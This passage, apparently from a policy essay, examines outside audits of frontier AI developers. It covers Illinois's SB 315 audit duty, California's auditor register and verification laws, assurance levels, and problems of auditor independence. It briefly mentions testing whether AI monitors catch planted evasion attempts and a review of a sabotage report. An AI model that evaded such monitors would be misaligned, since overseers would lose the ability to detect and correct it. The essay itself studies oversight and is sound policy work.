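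| The monitors catch at least 95% of planted attempts to evade them | Attempts that the auditor designs and the developer has not seen |

The second claim resembles the rule OpenAI adopted after the break-in, and checking the third might have prevented the break-in. Together, the four claims would give a customer better grounds for confidence than any general assurance. They still would not prove that the system is controllable, so a careful auditor would sign them but not that broader claim.

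### The Illinois audit

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

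The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models, its summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements about safety. The duty to report a critical incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would check whether the developer has a procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe one, but need not check whether the developer reported a particular incident on time. Lawyers' summaries suggest a broader scope; *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations.

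Within its scope, the audit should cover what the developer actually does. The section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework promises a security review before every release, the auditor can run the check described above. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions are understandable for material that would help a thief, but they will make the auditor's work harder to review later. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the models themselves, so an auditor who wants them will have to argue that they are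 reasonably necessary or get them into the contract.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

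The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. It must also set out the methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Law firms differ on which version the state receives. Cooley writes that the developer provides "the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) specify a redacted copy. The statute supports the second reading. It requires the developer to "transmit a copy of the redacted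 report" to both offices and, if they ask for access to the report, to grant it "with redactions".

The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests. The Illinois General Assembly therefore seems to have expected officials to obtain unredacted copies sometimes, perhaps in an investigation, but the audit provisions do not give them one automatically.

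A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. Developers may instead follow a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, it must require comparable outside audits.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. The six companies that have pledged to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 could use those auditors' work as a trial.

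### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

Unlike Illinois, California has chosen to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them, the opposite approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

The first, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Auditors may not assess their own work, or take part if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. The report must describe its limitations, including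 gaps in the evidence and matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. This rule is valuable because readers can easily assume that an auditor found no problems with a subject that was never examined.

Legislators weakened one safeguard while drafting the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. Licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

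The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The law explicitly makes hiring one optional.

In court, an audit under the law's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early draft would have created a legal presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut. Dropping the presumption was sensible while nobody knows how good the audits will be, but it also removed the strongest reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit. An analysis for the California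 State Assembly describes another abandoned idea, a set of advanced safety standards that would have let auditors recognise developers that exceed the legal minimum.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them, expects a bill in early 2027.

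Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California has to open its register, and the Illinois act does not require auditors to hold a licence.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors could both write "we found no breach" even if one spent three weeks with a developer's documents and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

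| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal records and interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
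| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and process, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and insiders have not colluded to defeat it | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

For the release rule, the levels differ mainly in how the auditor gets the list. At level 1, the auditor would accept the company's list and read the approvals. At level 2, the auditor would compare a sample with the logs and ask staff how releases happen in practice. At level 3, the auditor would see new models go live and could compile the list independently. Level 4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume the company is trying to hide a model. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking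 compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, but said they might become achievable in early and late 2027 respectively if investment began soon. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, but a rating this low is hard to dismiss as self-praise. Six METR staff now have access at Anthropic that appears to go well beyond level 1.

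The Illinois act does not specify a level, so a developer could satisfy it with something close to level 1 if its auditor accepted that documents were enough. On these estimates, a level 2 audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for skipping the first audit, so the state cannot rely on the fine alone to ensure thorough audits.

An assurance level describes only how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so an auditor working at level 3 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's security is poor. A customer may misread "assurance level 2" as a grade for the model.

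### Too few auditors, and clients who pay them

Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Despite the shortage, a dozen or so audits a year might be enough if the EU code drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 companies is right. An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the attacks and model tests, while remaining answerable for the whole audit.

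A small market makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to independence. A firm that audited only four frontier developers would get an average of a quarter of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. Many of the best experts also own shares in the companies, often private ones whose shares are hard to sell quickly. Their proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

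Payment is the more serious problem. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors stake their reputations on their work, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books.

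After Enron, the United States created a board that inspects the work of companies' financial auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI and would like to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the client. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditor. Officials can choose badly or come under political pressure, but the auditor would no longer depend on the company under examination for the contract.

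### Secrecy, immature tests and paperwork

Some secrecy about security is unavoidable, but companies also want to limit their legal exposure. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Illinois does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but readers of a redacted report cannot tell which ground applies to a passage, while a regulator with the full report could. The state's public records exemption already covers a full copy given to a regulator, so the legislature could require developers to submit one without exposing their secrets to the public.

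Auditors also need confidentiality, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent.

A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", according to Citizen Portal, because AI auditing has no objective standards and a register of auditors without them would breed distrust. Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. The objection is strong for claims about controllability or resistance to attack, where the tests themselves are uncertain, but weak for claims about releases, access to weights or response times, which an auditor can check against logs today. The Chamber is right that customers may treat a registration number as a mark of quality. California will publish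 a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display the number in their advertisements, and few customers will look up the notice.

The last objection is that auditors will check documents and miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which they link to excessive self-certification under commercial pressure. An AI auditor could likewise find every approval signed and filed at a company whose reviewers never refuse anything. Auditors should therefore be required to test what the documents describe. They can compare approvals with server logs, hire specialists to try to break the controls, and ask engineers what happens when a review might delay a launch. They should also be free to widen the audit when they find something odd, because a company can prepare for a fixed checklist.

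Financial auditors have long struggled with a public that thinks a clean audit rules out fraud. AI auditors can reduce the same misunderstanding by stating the limits of their checks beside the verdict. An auditor who reports only that "the developer substantially complied" gives customers very little information. Customers would know what to ask for next if the auditor instead wrote, "We checked 60 of 400 releases against the server logs, found no breach, and did not test whether the models resist attack."
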